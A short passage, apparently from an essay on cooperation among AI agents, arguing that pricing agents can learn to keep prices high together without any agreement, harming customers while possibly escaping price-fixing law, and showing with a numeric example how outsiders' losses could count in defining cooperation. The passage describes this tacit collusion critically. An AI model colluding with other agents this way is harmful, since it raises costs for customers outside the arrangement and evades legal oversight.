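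Outsiders can't retaliate or refuse to play, so nothing in the agents' own rewards discourages them from harming outsiders. An agent that gives up its owner's profits for strangers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a company might argue that its agent should serve the people who deploy it and leave protecting everyone else to the law. But the law may not help much, since cases against price-fixing often rely on evidence of an agreement, and programs can learn to keep prices high without one.

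A designer who accepts the second argument can count outsiders' losses when defining cooperation. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 by keeping prices high and 1 by competing, and high prices cost customers 6. High prices then raise the sellers' joint reward by 4 but lower the total for everyone by 2. Under this definition, cutting prices counts as cooperation, so a good agent should not punish a rival for doing it. That agent would lose marks on an ordinary test of reciprocity for failing to retaliate.
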